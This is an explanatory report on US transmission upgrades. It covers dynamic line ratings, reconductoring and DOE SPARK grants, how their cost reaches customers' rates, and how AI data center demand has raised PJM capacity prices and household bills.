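Some projects save money by avoiding construction. In Scotland, SP Energy Networks spent about $240,000 on dynamic ratings for two circuits and avoided a $2.25 million rebuild. Britain's National Grid estimates that its power flow control devices will save £400 million over seven years, partly because they cost less than conventional upgrades. The utility company AES estimated that dynamic ratings on one Indiana line would cost $45,000 per mile, compared with $590,000 per mile for new wires.

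These savings depend on what the utility would otherwise have built. Quier compared a $250,000 dynamic rating system with a $50 million rebuild. But PPL had also estimated that it could put new wires on the Susquehanna–Harwood lines for about $12 million. Compared with that option, the savings are less than a quarter as large.

### Projects with smaller gains

National Grid has also installed dynamic ratings in Britain, where they have raised capacity by an average of only 8 percent, according to The Electricity Forum's *National Grid expands dynamic line ratings to unlock existing overhead T&D capacity*. DOE's SPARK target is at least 25 percent. But a small percentage gain can be worth a lot on a heavily congested line, and National Grid is still expanding the program. It expects sensors on another 585 kilometers of line to save up to £50 million.

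Texas utility Oncor spent about $4.8 million on dynamic ratings for eight lines and gained an average of 6 to 14 percent more capacity than under temperature-adjusted limits. On a Massachusetts line owned by National Grid's US business, the average gain was about 16 percent, but that excludes the hours when the dynamic limit was lower than the temperature-adjusted one. This happened 22 percent of the time in summer and 27 percent in winter. In those hours, the sensors added no capacity but improved safety by showing that the line could carry less than operators would have assumed.

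The reported gain also depends heavily on which limit it is measured against. Great River Energy, a Minnesota cooperative, found that dynamic ratings raised one line's summer capacity by 50.5 percent over its old seasonal limit, according to Tsuchida. Adjusting for air temperature alone would have raised it by 20.1 percent, so the dynamic limit was only about 25 percent higher than the temperature-adjusted one.

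This matters for future savings because temperature adjustments are becoming standard. PJM began using them in March 2026, and other grid operators are due to follow by 2028. Oncor once estimated that 5 percent more capacity would relieve up to 60 percent of congestion, and that 10 percent more would relieve most of it. If that holds elsewhere, temperature adjustments will bring many of the easiest savings with or without SPARK, and dynamic ratings will be most useful on lines that are still congested afterward.

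Relieving one line can also shift congestion to another. American Electric Power put three sensors on its Cook–Olive line and collected data from November 2016 to August 2017. In a simulation based on the project, congestion costs on the line fell by $11 million, but total congestion costs fell by only $4.2 million, according to PJM. Higher congestion elsewhere offset the rest. If PPL's project had the same ratio, its $64 million would shrink to about $24 million. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio elsewhere on the grid, but the example shows that a figure for a single line can greatly overstate the total saving.

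### What computer models predict

Modeled savings are much larger than measured ones, mainly because the models cover whole regions and often assume that new power plants will use the added capacity.

A well-known 2021 study by the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, simulated the Kansas and Oklahoma grid in 2025 with dynamic ratings, power flow control and switching software all in use. Both states are in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid region with a lot of wind power. In the simulation, about 5,250 MW of new wind and solar power could connect to the grid, compared with about 2,580 MW without these technologies. The cost of producing electricity fell by about $175 million a year, for an initial investment of about $90 million.

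Brattle then scaled its results up to the whole country and estimated savings of more than $5 billion a year. As InkFreeNews notes, the WATT Coalition commissioned the study. The national figure depends on a windy region with many projects waiting to connect being representative of the rest of the country. Much of the saving comes from new wind and solar plants replacing fuel. SPARK excludes projects that include such plants, so Brattle's results don't apply directly to it.

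A 2024 study by RMI, a clean-energy research group, has a similar design. It found that an investment of about $100 million across Illinois, Indiana, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia would reduce production costs by about $1 billion a year, according to a summary by MIT CEEPR (2024), an energy policy center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Congestion in the whole of PJM cost $1.8 billion in 2024, according to the AMP and WATT Coalitions. A saving that large from such a small investment is plausible only if the upgrades also bring in a lot of new, cheap generation, as RMI assumed.

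Newer modeling by Gridraven uses PJM's temperature-adjusted limits as its baseline, which is more realistic than the baselines in older studies. Energy Central reported in June 2026 that the company had found an average of 14 percent unused capacity on PJM's congested lines, worth about $49 million a month. Over a year, that would be nearly $600 million, or a little under a fifth of PJM's congestion costs in 2025. However, Gridraven sells dynamic rating software, so it has an interest in the result.

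The main estimate for replacing wires on existing routes comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and GridLab, a nonprofit consultancy. They modeled how the US power system would expand if utilities could build new long-distance lines only at roughly the slow pace of recent years. They found that replacing wires could then provide over 80 percent of the new capacity between regions needed to reach more than 90 percent clean electricity by 2035. RMI cites the study's estimate of $180 billion in savings by 2050 in its affordability toolkit.

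Spread over about 25 years, that is roughly $7 billion a year, or between 1 and 2 percent of what Americans currently pay for electricity. The estimate also depends on the limit on new lines. If utilities could build them faster, replacing old wires would save less by comparison. The estimate is also for reconductoring on a national scale, whereas SPARK covers wire replacement or rebuilding on only about 1,500 miles of line.

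Canary Media's *How sensors, software, and other tech could help Ohio's aging power grid* describes a 2025 law that required Ohio's utility commission to study the costs and benefits of these technologies. The commission has since published its report. It has also identified upgrades, to be funded by Ohio's SPARK grant, that could add the equivalent of 5,820 MW of capacity. Newsroom America's *DeWine Announces $273 Million U.S. DOE Grant to Upgrade Ohio's Electric Grid* (2026), which reproduces the governor's announcement, adds that this would effectively remove the need for additional power plants or lines. That goes too far, since the upgrades don't generate power. Nor can the capacity figure be converted into a dollar saving without assumptions about how often the lines would be full and what power would flow over them.

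All of these forecasts depend on such assumptions. Four consumer, environmental and solar groups (CAC, ELPC, SUN and VS) told Indiana's regulator that models are highly sensitive to expected growth in demand and generation. They recommended checking models against past conditions and testing several scenarios.

### How much congestion there is to relieve

Total US congestion costs were $12 billion in 2024, according to a draft DOE study from July 2026 that Utility Dive summarized. They were $11 billion in 2023 and $21 billion in 2022, when gas prices were high and the weather severe. DOE expects them to keep rising. *Transmission Congestion for 2024* (2025), by Grid Strategies, a consulting firm that favors more transmission, also puts the 2024 total at over $12 billion. Before 2021, the yearly cost was at most $6 billion to $8 billion.

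National totals like these are partly estimated, because large areas of the country have no organized market that publishes congestion costs. *Transmission Congestion Costs Rise Again in U.S. RTOs* (Doying, Goggin and Sherman, 2023) counted $12.1 billion in congestion costs for 2022 in organized markets outside California. It then scaled this up to $20.8 billion for the whole country, so about two-fifths of the total is extrapolated.

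Still, the totals give a rough ceiling for what congestion relief could save. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so $12 billion in congestion costs comes to about $3 per megawatt-hour, or about $2.60 a month for a household using 860 kilowatt-hours. Eliminating all congestion in the country would therefore save the average household about $2 to $3 a month at 2024 levels, if customers bore the full cost of congestion and got all of the benefit.

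The figure is higher in some places and years, including PJM since 2025, and it leaves out other savings, such as a reduced need for local power plants.

The Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) found that most congestion costs occur in 5 percent of hours, so an upgrade's value depends on how much it helps in a few hundred hours a year. This may be why congestion on PPL's line could cost $66 million in one winter and far less in an average year. For the same reason, a good project could look disappointing in a mild year.

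### Why these savings may not show up on bills

The utilities and grid operators behind these results mostly measured congestion or production costs, which differ from what households pay. For the city that needs 1,000 MW, a line with room for all of its power reduces congestion revenue by $18,000 an hour. Its customers save between $12,000 an hour, if they had been getting all of that revenue back, and $30,000 an hour, if they had been getting none. PPL's $64 million drop in congestion costs could therefore be more or less than what customers saved.

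A saving can be hard to see once it is spread across a large region. The $64 million saving from PPL's line equals about 2 percent of PJM's congestion costs in 2025, which rose by about $1.4 billion that year. A household in eastern Pennsylvania could have benefited from the project and still faced higher wholesale costs two years later. Fixed-price contracts and utility purchasing schedules would also have delayed or obscured the effect.

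Savings from avoided construction are even less visible. If a utility spends $240,000 instead of $2.25 million, its customers avoid a future increase, but their bills don't go down.

### Are US utilities slow to adopt these tools?

If upgrades can pay for themselves within months, why haven't utilities made more of them? Julia Selker, who heads the WATT Coalition, told Levy and Daly that US utilities lag behind those in places like Europe, even though the federal government has spent money developing and testing the technologies. Drew Maloney, chief executive of the Edison Electric Institute, replied that utilities already make a "significant investment" in new grid technology each year, partly to prevent outages.

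Both groups have a stake in the argument. The WATT Coalition's members sell grid-enhancing technologies. The Edison Electric Institute represents for-profit utilities, which generally earn a return on the money they invest, so they make less profit from a $1 million set of sensors than from a $50 million rebuild. Maloney also didn't answer Selker's point, since a utility can spend heavily on its grid while making little use of these technologies.

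The record mostly supports Selker on dynamic ratings. Belgium's grid operator uses them on 33 lines, and Slovenia's has used them on 31 lines since 2016. PPL, which started with three line segments in 2022, was the first US utility to use dynamic ratings in both daily operations and the wholesale market. The record is different for new wires, with more than 40 US utilities having installed advanced types, according to Okullo and colleagues. Southern California Edison has installed more than 385 miles of them.

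Utilities also have technical reasons for caution. Members of the user group behind Okullo and colleagues' report said that planners can't count on favorable weather years in advance, and that their software usually tests only a few fixed conditions. Some worried about how newer wires would age. Others opposed a universal requirement to evaluate the technologies because it would add costs in regions where the benefits are small. In 2024, FERC suggested requiring ratings that reflect wind on certain congested lines, but had not made a final decision by July 2026, according to Tsuchida.

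A dispute in Indiana shows how hard it can be to tell whether a utility is being cautious about these technologies or is just reluctant to use them. Indiana Michigan Power, a subsidiary of American Electric Power, reported in February 2026 that its system had little congestion and therefore few cost-effective uses for them. The WATT Coalition and AMP Coalition called this "puzzling", because PJM's market monitor had found over $493 million of congestion in the parent company's PJM territory in 2025. That territory covers several states, so the total is weak evidence of congestion on Indiana Michigan Power's system. But the groups also pointed out that one of the utility's lines, Twin Branch–Meridian, was among the most congested in PJM that year.

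The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Transmission Technologies Study* (2026), completed in September, has since given utilities a more consistent, step-by-step way to match a problem on the grid with technologies that might solve it. Utilities would still need to do engineering work to find out whether a particular upgrade is worthwhile.

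## Who pays the $3.35 billion that federal grants do not cover?

Electricity customers will probably pay most of it over several decades. Grant recipients must supply about 64 percent of SPARK's $5.25 billion, but those that own power lines can usually recover their share through the rates they charge. An upgrade therefore leaves customers better off only if it saves them more than it adds to their bills.

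### Where recipients get their share

Recipients can cover their share with their own cash or private loans, under the National Energy Technology Laboratory's full funding notice for SPARK, titled *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (IIJA)* after the 2021 law. They generally can't count other federal grants, DOE loans, or money they expect to earn from the project after the grant period ends. A utility must therefore raise its share first and collect it from customers later.

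DOE also refused to consider applications that budgeted a significant share for customer rebates. Households are therefore unlikely to see SPARK money as a credit on their bills, and any benefit will have to come through rates.

In an earlier round of the same program, some recipients contributed the minimum or only slightly more. The Grid Deployment Office's *Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships (GRIP) Program Projects*, a list from October 2023, shows Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, adding $100.3 million to a grant of $100 million. The city-owned utility in Chattanooga matched its $32.4 million grant exactly.

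SPARK's recipients are contributing well over half of project costs on average, although the projects with published budgets are all close to an even split. If every recipient paid exactly half, their total would be $1.9 billion, about $1.45 billion less than the $3.35 billion they are contributing. Projects without published budgets must account for most of that difference. One may be the Three Corners Connector, the planned direct-current line between Colorado and Oklahoma that Pattanaik described, since a new long-distance line costs much more than new wires on old towers.

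### How an investment becomes a yearly charge

Regulators let a for-profit utility collect a set amount each year, its revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = rate base × allowed return + depreciation + taxes + operating costs

The rate base is what the utility has invested, minus the depreciation customers have already paid. The allowed return covers interest to lenders and profit for shareholders. Customers repay the original investment through depreciation, a yearly charge spread over the life of the equipment.

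Suppose a utility spends $100 million on an upgrade that will last 40 years. It borrows half the money at 5 percent interest, and shareholders supply the other half and earn 10 percent, so the average return is 7.5 percent. With typical taxes and upkeep, the first-year cost is about 12 percent of the investment, a percentage utilities call the carrying charge. The table shows the same upgrade with and without a federal grant that covers half the cost.

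| First-year cost to customers | No grant | $50 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Return to lenders and shareholders | $7.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Depreciation | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Income taxes | $1.3 million | $0.65 million |
| Property taxes and upkeep | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Total | $12.0 million | $6.35 million |

The grant cuts the yearly cost by slightly less than half because the utility still has to maintain the whole line. Carrying charges vary with interest rates, taxes and the life of the equipment, so 12 percent is approximate.

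The charge falls over time as the rate base shrinks. In the 21st year, customers would pay about $7.6 million for the upgrade without a grant. Over 40 years, they would pay roughly $308 million without the grant and $168 million with it, before adjusting for inflation. The $50 million grant would therefore save them about $140 million, but much of the savings would take decades to arrive, so they are worth far less in today's money.

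Customers may also still be paying for the old wires. If a utility removes equipment before it has fully depreciated, regulators normally let the utility keep recovering the remaining cost from customers.

### Can a utility profit from grant money?

A utility normally can't earn a return on the part of a project that a grant pays for. Under FERC's accounting rules, a utility subtracts any contribution toward construction from the asset's recorded cost. A $100 million line with a $50 million grant therefore goes into the rate base at $50 million, and customers don't pay a return or depreciation on the other $50 million. State regulators generally treat grants the same way.

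Congress also wrote the rule into law for one part of SPARK. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a company that receives a Grid Resilience grant "may not seek cost recovery" for the portion the grant funded. The same provision lets the company recover the rest through "traditional or incentive-based ratemaking". Incentive-based ratemaking can include a higher return than usual. Raising shareholders' return by half a percentage point would add $125,000 a year, plus taxes, to the cost in the example with a grant.

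The ban covers only the $427 million set aside for Grid Resilience, or about 22 percent of the federal money. The section of the law behind the Grid Innovation grants contains no such ban, so customers rely on regulators to apply the ordinary accounting rules.

How much the grant helps customers also depends on what the utility would have done without it. If the utility would have made the same upgrade anyway, the grant saves customers $5.65 million in the first year. If the utility would have done nothing, customers pay $6.35 million more than before, and the upgrade has to save them at least that much to be worthwhile.

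The second case may be common. Another part of Title 42 requires Grid Resilience grants to pay for work that is "supplemental" to what a utility had already planned for the year. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said he doesn't know which projects would have gone ahead without federal help. If a project depends on its grant, describing the federal money as a discount on customers' bills would be misleading.

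### What if the federal money doesn't arrive?

DOE has canceled grants from this program before. In 2025 it reviewed hundreds of energy awards, and in May it canceled 24 worth about $3.7 billion, according to *Continued uncertainty* (2026), an analysis by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. That October, DOE sent cancellation notices for more than $2 billion in GRIP awards, according to Latitude Media's *Does new SPARK grid funding mean that the dust is settling*. Former DOE officials told the publication that SPARK would test whether the department, with a smaller staff, could still get money to recipients.

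If DOE cancelled a grant partway through a project, customers could pay more. Suppose DOE pays only $20 million of the promised $50 million and the utility finishes the $100 million upgrade with its own money. Its rate base is then $80 million, and the first-year charge rises from $6.35 million to about $9.7 million. The utility could instead stop work, but it might still ask regulators to let it charge customers for what it had already spent.

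### From a utility's costs to a household's bill

Most for-profit utilities recover transmission costs through formula rates. FERC approves the formula once, and the utility enters its latest costs every year. Many enter forecast costs and later correct for any difference from actual costs. Customers and state officials can question the figures, but the rate changes each year without a full rate case. A SPARK upgrade could therefore affect transmission charges within about a year of entering service, or sooner if FERC lets the utility earn a return during construction.

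Where several utilities share a regional grid, the operator's rules determine which of them pay for a line. One such operator, the Southwest Power Pool, divides the cost mainly according to the line's voltage. For projects in its regional plan, it generally spreads the cost of lines of at least 300 kilovolts across the whole region. For lines between 100 and 300 kilovolts, it spreads a third of the cost across the region and charges the rest to the local area. Customers in the local area pay the full cost of lines below 100 kilovolts.

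PJM's rules also depend on why a line is being built. For the largest projects in its regional plan, PJM charges half the cost to all utilities according to their peak demand and the other half to those that benefit most. For smaller projects that it orders to relieve congestion, PJM charges the areas where it expects customers to save. But if a utility plans a local project on its own, customers in its area normally pay the whole cost, even if much of the saving goes elsewhere.

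PPL expected its own customers to receive 16 percent of the benefit from new wires on its Juniata–Cumberland line. If a project with the same spread of benefits cost $6.35 million a year, PPL's area would pay about $1 million if costs were divided according to benefit, but the full $6.35 million if the project were local.

State regulators then decide how households, businesses and industry share the cost. They generally can't stop a utility from recovering transmission charges that FERC has approved, but they have some choice in how to divide them. One common method divides the charges by each group's share of demand at the busiest hours, and another by its share of total electricity use.

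Suppose households account for 50 percent of peak demand in a utility's area but only 40 percent of electricity use, because their air conditioners run on the same hot afternoons. If there are 500,000 households, the $6.35 million charge costs each of them $6.35 a year when regulators divide it by peak demand and $5.08 when they divide it by electricity use. Regulators can also assign some costs directly to data centers, as they have ordered Dominion to do, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission*.

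In states where one utility owns both the power plants and the wires, the utility may have to wait until its next rate case to recover the cost of an upgrade. Its shareholders bear the cost until then, so customers' bills usually still rise, but later.

### Three projects

The table applies the 12 percent carrying charge to the recipients' share of the cost of three SPARK projects, on the assumption that for-profit utilities recover that whole share through their rates.

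| Project | Federal money | Recipients' share | First-year charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio utility commission | $136 million | $137 million | $16.4 million |
| PPL's Montour line | $71.5 million | At least $71.5 million | At least $8.6 million |
| Pitch Aeronautics and Ameren | $37.0 million | $38.5 million | $4.6 million |

Accounts differ on how much of the Ohio project's money is federal. The governor's announcement, reproduced by Newsroom America, describes the full $273 million as a federal grant and allocates $137 million of it to the state's utility commission. But The Vindicator's *Ohio’s electric infrastructure to get $273M upgrade* (2026) reports that DOE is providing $136 million and Ohio's utilities $137 million. *Federal government to invest more than $100 million in Ohio's electric grid* (Shillcock, 2026) also describes a federal contribution that private investment will match.

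The even split is much more likely, because recipients have to supply at least half and $273 million would exceed $250 million, the top of DOE's expected range for a single grant. Half of $273 million is $136.5 million, so the $137 million going to the commission is probably the federal half, rounded up.

Neither the governor's announcement nor The Vindicator's report mentions that utilities could recover their half from customers. The $16.4 million charge would come to about $3 per customer in the first year if it were spread evenly over Ohio's more than five million electricity customers. Households would pay less than that on average because businesses use more power. Customers in other PJM states could also pay some of the cost.

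PPL's grant is for its Montour Grid Resilience and Advanced Reconductoring Project (PPL Electric Utilities, 2026). Levy and Daly place the roughly 30 miles of line in northern Pennsylvania. Given the size of the grant and the type of recipient, the money probably comes from the Grid Resilience funding area. If so, PPL is too large for the small-utility discount and would have to contribute at least $71.5 million, and the law would bar it from charging customers for the federal part.

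A total of at least $143 million works out to about $4.8 million per mile, roughly eight times what the utility company AES estimated for new wires on a line in Indiana. PPL's project therefore probably includes more than wires, such as new towers or substation equipment. If PPL's 1.4 million customers split the whole $8.6 million charge equally, each would pay about $6 in the first year, close to the $7 they may have gained from dynamic ratings in the winter of 2022–23.

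PPL is also trying to change how it charges for transmission. Ten days before the SPARK announcement, it asked Pennsylvania's utility commission to approve a new rider, or special provision in its rates, according to PPL Electric Utilities' *PPL Electric Proposes New Customer Protection Transmission Rider* (2026). The commission's decision could affect how the cost of the Montour line is divided among groups of customers.

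The Pitch Aeronautics project's costs are harder to trace because the main applicant is a technology company. EconoTimes lists three utilities that would host the equipment: Ameren Missouri, Ameren Illinois and Farmington Electric Utility System, a city-owned utility in New Mexico. Ameren can seek to recover what it spends on new wires and sensors. Any money that Pitch contributes would not enter a utility's rate base, so the $4.6 million is an upper estimate of the amount that could.

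### Cooperatives, public power and state agencies

Members of electric cooperatives pay rates that cover operating costs, loan payments and a modest margin that lenders require. Borrowing $50 million at 5 percent over 30 years would cost a cooperative about $3.25 million a year, or roughly $4 million with upkeep. A for-profit utility would charge $6.35 million in the first year for the same investment, though its charge would decline over time while the cooperative's loan payments would stay the same.

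Many cooperatives could qualify for the lower cost share that Grid Resilience offers utilities selling no more than 4 million megawatt-hours a year, enough to supply nearly 390,000 average households. Even if the government paid three-quarters of a $20 million project, a qualifying cooperative would need to borrow $5 million. Its loan payments would be about $325,000 a year, or around $16 per member for a cooperative with 20,000 members.

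City-owned utilities work similarly, and they can often borrow more cheaply because investors don't pay federal income tax on the interest. TVA is federally owned but funds its power system through electricity sales and bonds. Its share of its SPARK project is about $80 million. Borrowing that amount on the same terms would cost $5.2 million a year, or less than 0.05 percent of TVA's annual revenue of more than $12 billion. Customers would hardly notice the charge on their bills, and the savings may also be too small to notice.

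State agencies generally don't own transmission lines, but companies can take part in Grid Innovation grants as subrecipients, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A state agency can pass the federal money to a utility, which contributes its own share and owns the improved line. This affects customers in much the same way as if the utility had received the grant directly.

A state could also cover part of the cost with its own tax revenue, which would leave utilities less to add to their rate base.

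### How much could enter rates?

If all $3.35 billion in the Department of Energy's total went into electricity rates at a 12 percent carrying charge, customers would pay about $400 million in the first full year. They wouldn't face the increase all at once, because recipients have up to four years to finish their projects.

The true figure is likely to be lower. Universities, nonprofits and technology companies such as Pitch Aeronautics could apply for Smart Grid money, and they don't have electricity customers. Cooperatives and public power systems have lower financing costs. Large customers may pay for some equipment up front, and utilities normally subtract those payments from the rate base, as they do with grants. Regulators can also refuse to let a utility recover money it spent unwisely.

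The Three Corners Connector could make the biggest difference. The developer of such a line may recover its costs by selling capacity to utilities and power producers under long-term contracts. Customers would still pay part of the cost if their utility signed a contract, but the investment would not go into the utility's rate base. If none of the $1.45 billion above an even split were added to rates, the first-year charge for the whole program would be closer to $230 million than $400 million.

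Households also pay for the $1.9 billion in grants, as taxpayers. That averages about $15 per US household, but people with higher incomes pay more. Congress provided the money in 2021, so SPARK doesn't require a new tax. Taxpayers in the 24 states without a project are helping to pay for upgrades in the other 26.

### Do utilities earn more by building more?

Consumer advocates have long worried that regulation rewards utilities for spending, since their profit depends on how much they invest. Economists call the resulting tendency to overinvest the Averch–Johnson effect, after the two who described it in 1962.

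On the assumptions above, a $50 million rebuild would earn shareholders $2.5 million in the first year, while $1 million of sensors would earn them $50,000. Customers would pay about $6 million for the rebuild and $120,000 for the sensors. If the utility pays for software through a subscription, it usually counts the cost as an operating expense and earns no profit on it.

Advocates also argue that regulators do too little to check whether some transmission projects are needed. In 2023 the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, a state office that represents household customers, complained to FERC about local projects that utilities plan themselves. PJM checks that these projects won't harm the grid but doesn't decide whether they are needed, and Ohio's regulators don't review the need for many of them. Formula rates let utilities recover the cost each year without a full rate case.

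Utilities reply that they have a duty to keep the power on, that much of the grid is old, and that growing demand requires new lines. They point out that PJM lets customers and other interested groups comment on local projects. They also say investors won't supply the money without a reasonable return.

Utility Dive lists a report that American Electric Power, which owns many of Ohio's transmission lines, has raised its investment plan by 30 percent. The increase raises the company's potential profits, but one would also expect it from a utility facing rapid growth in demand. The size of the plan alone can't show whether cheaper options would have been enough.

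A 50 percent SPARK grant halves a utility's profit on any given project, which weakens its incentive to invest. But the grant can also lead utilities to invest in projects they would otherwise have put off. If for-profit utilities invested the full $3.35 billion and shareholders supplied half of it, nearly $170 million of the $400 million that customers paid in the first full year would be profit.

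Some supporters of grid-enhancing technologies want to let utilities keep part of the resulting savings. If a $1 million set of sensors saved $12 million a year and the utility could keep a quarter, it would earn $3 million, more than it would earn from the $50 million rebuild. Customers would keep the other $9 million. Regulators would have to agree on how much the sensors had saved, which is difficult because estimates for PPL's lines differ widely.

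SPARK has no such reward, and the size of its grants favors larger projects. DOE expected the smallest grants to be about $10 million, which for most applicants means a project of at least $20 million. PPL's $1 million sensor project would have been far too small on its own. A utility could still include sensors in a larger project, as Ameren plans to do.

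## Are AI data centers raising household electricity bills?

AI data centers are very probably raising household electricity bills in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed, and most national studies cover only the period through 2024, before the largest price increases linked to data centers reached customers.

### How fast prices are rising

US households will pay an average of about 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026, according to the November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). They paid 17.2 cents in 2025 and 16.5 cents in 2024, so the price will have risen by about 10 percent in two years. EIA expects a smaller increase in 2027, to 18.7 cents.

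Electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation before 2025. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) calculates that average rates grew by 5.2 percent a year from 2021 to 2024, while core consumer prices grew by 5.8 percent. But in the year to November 2025, electricity prices rose 6.9 percent and consumer prices overall rose 2.7 percent, according to federal data in the Washington Examiner's *Electricity prices rose in November against backdrop of surging energy demand*. EIA's annual averages imply a smaller increase for 2025, about 4 percent, which is still faster than inflation.

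If inflation had stayed at 2.7 percent in both years, a price that rose only with inflation would have reached about 17.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026. The remaining 0.8 cents of the national increase, which inflation would not explain, comes to about $7 a month for a household using 860 kilowatt-hours.

The increases have been very uneven. California's average price rose by nearly 40 percent from 2021 to 2024. In 2025, many of the steepest increases were in states that PJM serves. According to EIA, residential prices in August 2025 were up about 6 percent nationally from a year earlier, but about 12 percent in Ohio, 13 percent in Virginia and 16 percent in Illinois. Prices fell that year in a few states, including Nevada and Hawaii. On the West Coast, the increases have slowed. Prices in the Pacific states were 19.11 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2021, and in its May 2026 outlook EIA expected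 them to rise by only 1.1 percent that summer, to 26.25 cents.

### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as five years earlier, according to figures Watten and colleagues take from EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities. EPRI projects a share of 9 to 17 percent by 2030. The federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has a central estimate of 11.8 percent and a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future*.

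Data centers cluster, so national shares understate their effect on some grids. In Virginia, they already use more than 20 percent of the electricity. PJM (2025) raised its peak forecast for 2027–28 by about 5,250 MW from the year before and attributed nearly 5,100 MW of that to data centers. Data center demand in PJM could grow by 70 GW by 2038, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). For comparison, PJM's total peak in recent summers has been around 160 GW.

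But forecasts can change quickly. In June 2026, EIA expected US power demand to grow by about 3 percent in 2027, according to figures in EnergyNow (2026). By November, it expected electricity generation, a closely related measure, to grow by only 1.2 percent. EIA also attributed part of the growth in 2026 to a hot summer, so data centers aren't the only reason demand is rising.

### Why new demand can raise or lower prices

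A new customer adds to the cost of running the power system but also helps pay for it. Much of that cost is fixed, because a utility has to pay for its poles, lines and plants however much electricity it sells. Higher sales spread those costs over more electricity. But if the utility has to build more or run expensive plants to serve the new customer, costs can grow faster than sales.

Suppose a utility that owns its plants sells 10 million MWh a year, and data centers then add another 2 million MWh.

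| | Before | Room to spare | Tight supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 million MWh | 12 million MWh | 12 million MWh |
| Fixed costs | $600 million | $600 million | $800 million |
| Fuel and purchased power, per MWh | $40 | $43 | $50 |
| Total cost | $1,000 million | $1,116 million | $1,400 million |
| Average price per kilowatt-hour | 10.0 cents | 9.3 cents | 11.7 cents |

When the utility has spare capacity, the extra sales add $116 million in costs, or $58 per MWh. That is below the previous average of $100 per MWh, so the average price falls even though the utility spends more on fuel. When supply is tight, the extra sales cost $200 per MWh and the average price rises. In either case, regulators decide how to divide the total cost among customers, so households may do better or worse than the average customer.

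In organized markets like PJM's and Texas's, households have less protection from the cost of generation, because new demand can raise the wholesale price of all their power. Higher sales can still spread the cost of the wires over more electricity.

### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM's capacity market is the best-documented case of data centers raising costs. Charges from the auction for June 2024 to May 2025 totaled about $2.2 billion. The total rose to $14.7 billion in the next auction and has been higher in every auction since.

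Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much of each total is due to data centers by recalculating the auction without their demand.

| Year the auction covers | Price per MW per day | Total charges | Due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | $270 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026–27 | $329 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027–28 | $333 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
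| 2028–29 | $325 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The monitor estimated that data centers drove $6.3 billion in costs in the latest PJM capacity auction, held in July 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over all four auctions, data centers account for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion in costs, or 46 percent, according to BTW Media. A figure of 82 percent has also circulated for the 2026–27 auction, and appears in Energy Central's *Data centers ‘primary reason’ for high PJM capacity prices*. It means that data centers pushed charges 82 percent above what they would otherwise have been, not that they caused 82 percent of the total.

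The falling share in the table doesn't necessarily mean data centers matter less. The last three auctions hit a temporary price cap, which limits how far additional demand can push up the price. Without the cap, the July price would have been $554.72, about 70 percent higher, according to Power Magazine.

Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in costs for 2027–28 comes from data centers that developers have not built but could bring into service by the start of that year. PJM has to buy capacity ahead of time, so a forecast of higher demand raises prices whether or not it comes true. If developers cancel or delay some of the projects, households will have paid for demand that never appeared.

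High prices have so far attracted few of the new power plants that are supposed to eventually bring prices down. PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity in July. Only about 525 MW of it was new, including 208 MW from improvements to existing plants, according to Utility Dive. Nearly all the money will therefore go to plants that were already running.

The monitor's estimates also depend on other conditions in the market. Before the 2025–26 auction, power plants had retired and PJM had changed how it credits plants for being available in an emergency, which reduced the capacity they could sell. Spare supply was so limited that removing any one of these pressures, including data centers, would have lowered the price a lot, so their separate effects could add up to more than the whole increase. The $9.3 billion is best read as what customers would have saved without the data centers if nothing else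 had changed. The auction's design may also have contributed. The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, judged in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that the results of all three auctions through 2027–28 were not competitive.

Even with these reservations, it is hard to explain PJM's prices without data centers, since they account for almost all the forecast growth and PJM is already short of its reserve target.

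### From the auctions to household bills

The $6.3 billion for 2028–29 would add about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour if PJM's customers shared it evenly across the roughly 800 million MWh they use in a year. A household using 860 kilowatt-hours a month would pay a little under $7 a month. The full $16.4 billion would cost the same household nearly $18 a month, compared with about $2.40 for 2024–25 capacity charges.

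These are rough averages. Some utilities meet their needs with their own plants or long-term contracts, so their customers don't pay the auction price on everything. Households tend to pay more than an even share where they use more at peak times.

Local estimates are similar. After the 2025–26 auction, forecasters expected bills to rise by about $18 a month in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio. New Jersey's regulator announced increases of 17 to 20 percent starting in June 2025, mainly because of higher capacity prices. These figures cover the whole increase, not just the part due to data centers.

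The next auction added less to bills because prices were already high. PJM expected it to raise some customers' bills by 1.5 to 5 percent, according to Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction*. The capped price has barely moved since then, so the later auctions will mostly keep bills high rather than raise them much further. *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load*, by the environmental group NRDC, makes the same point and notes that customers will be paying these prices until May 2029.

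### States with growing demand have had lower price increases

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, which compared changes in state electricity prices from 2019 to 2024 with changes in demand. After adjusting for inflation, prices generally fell in the states where demand grew most and rose in states where it shrank. Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the analysis, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*.

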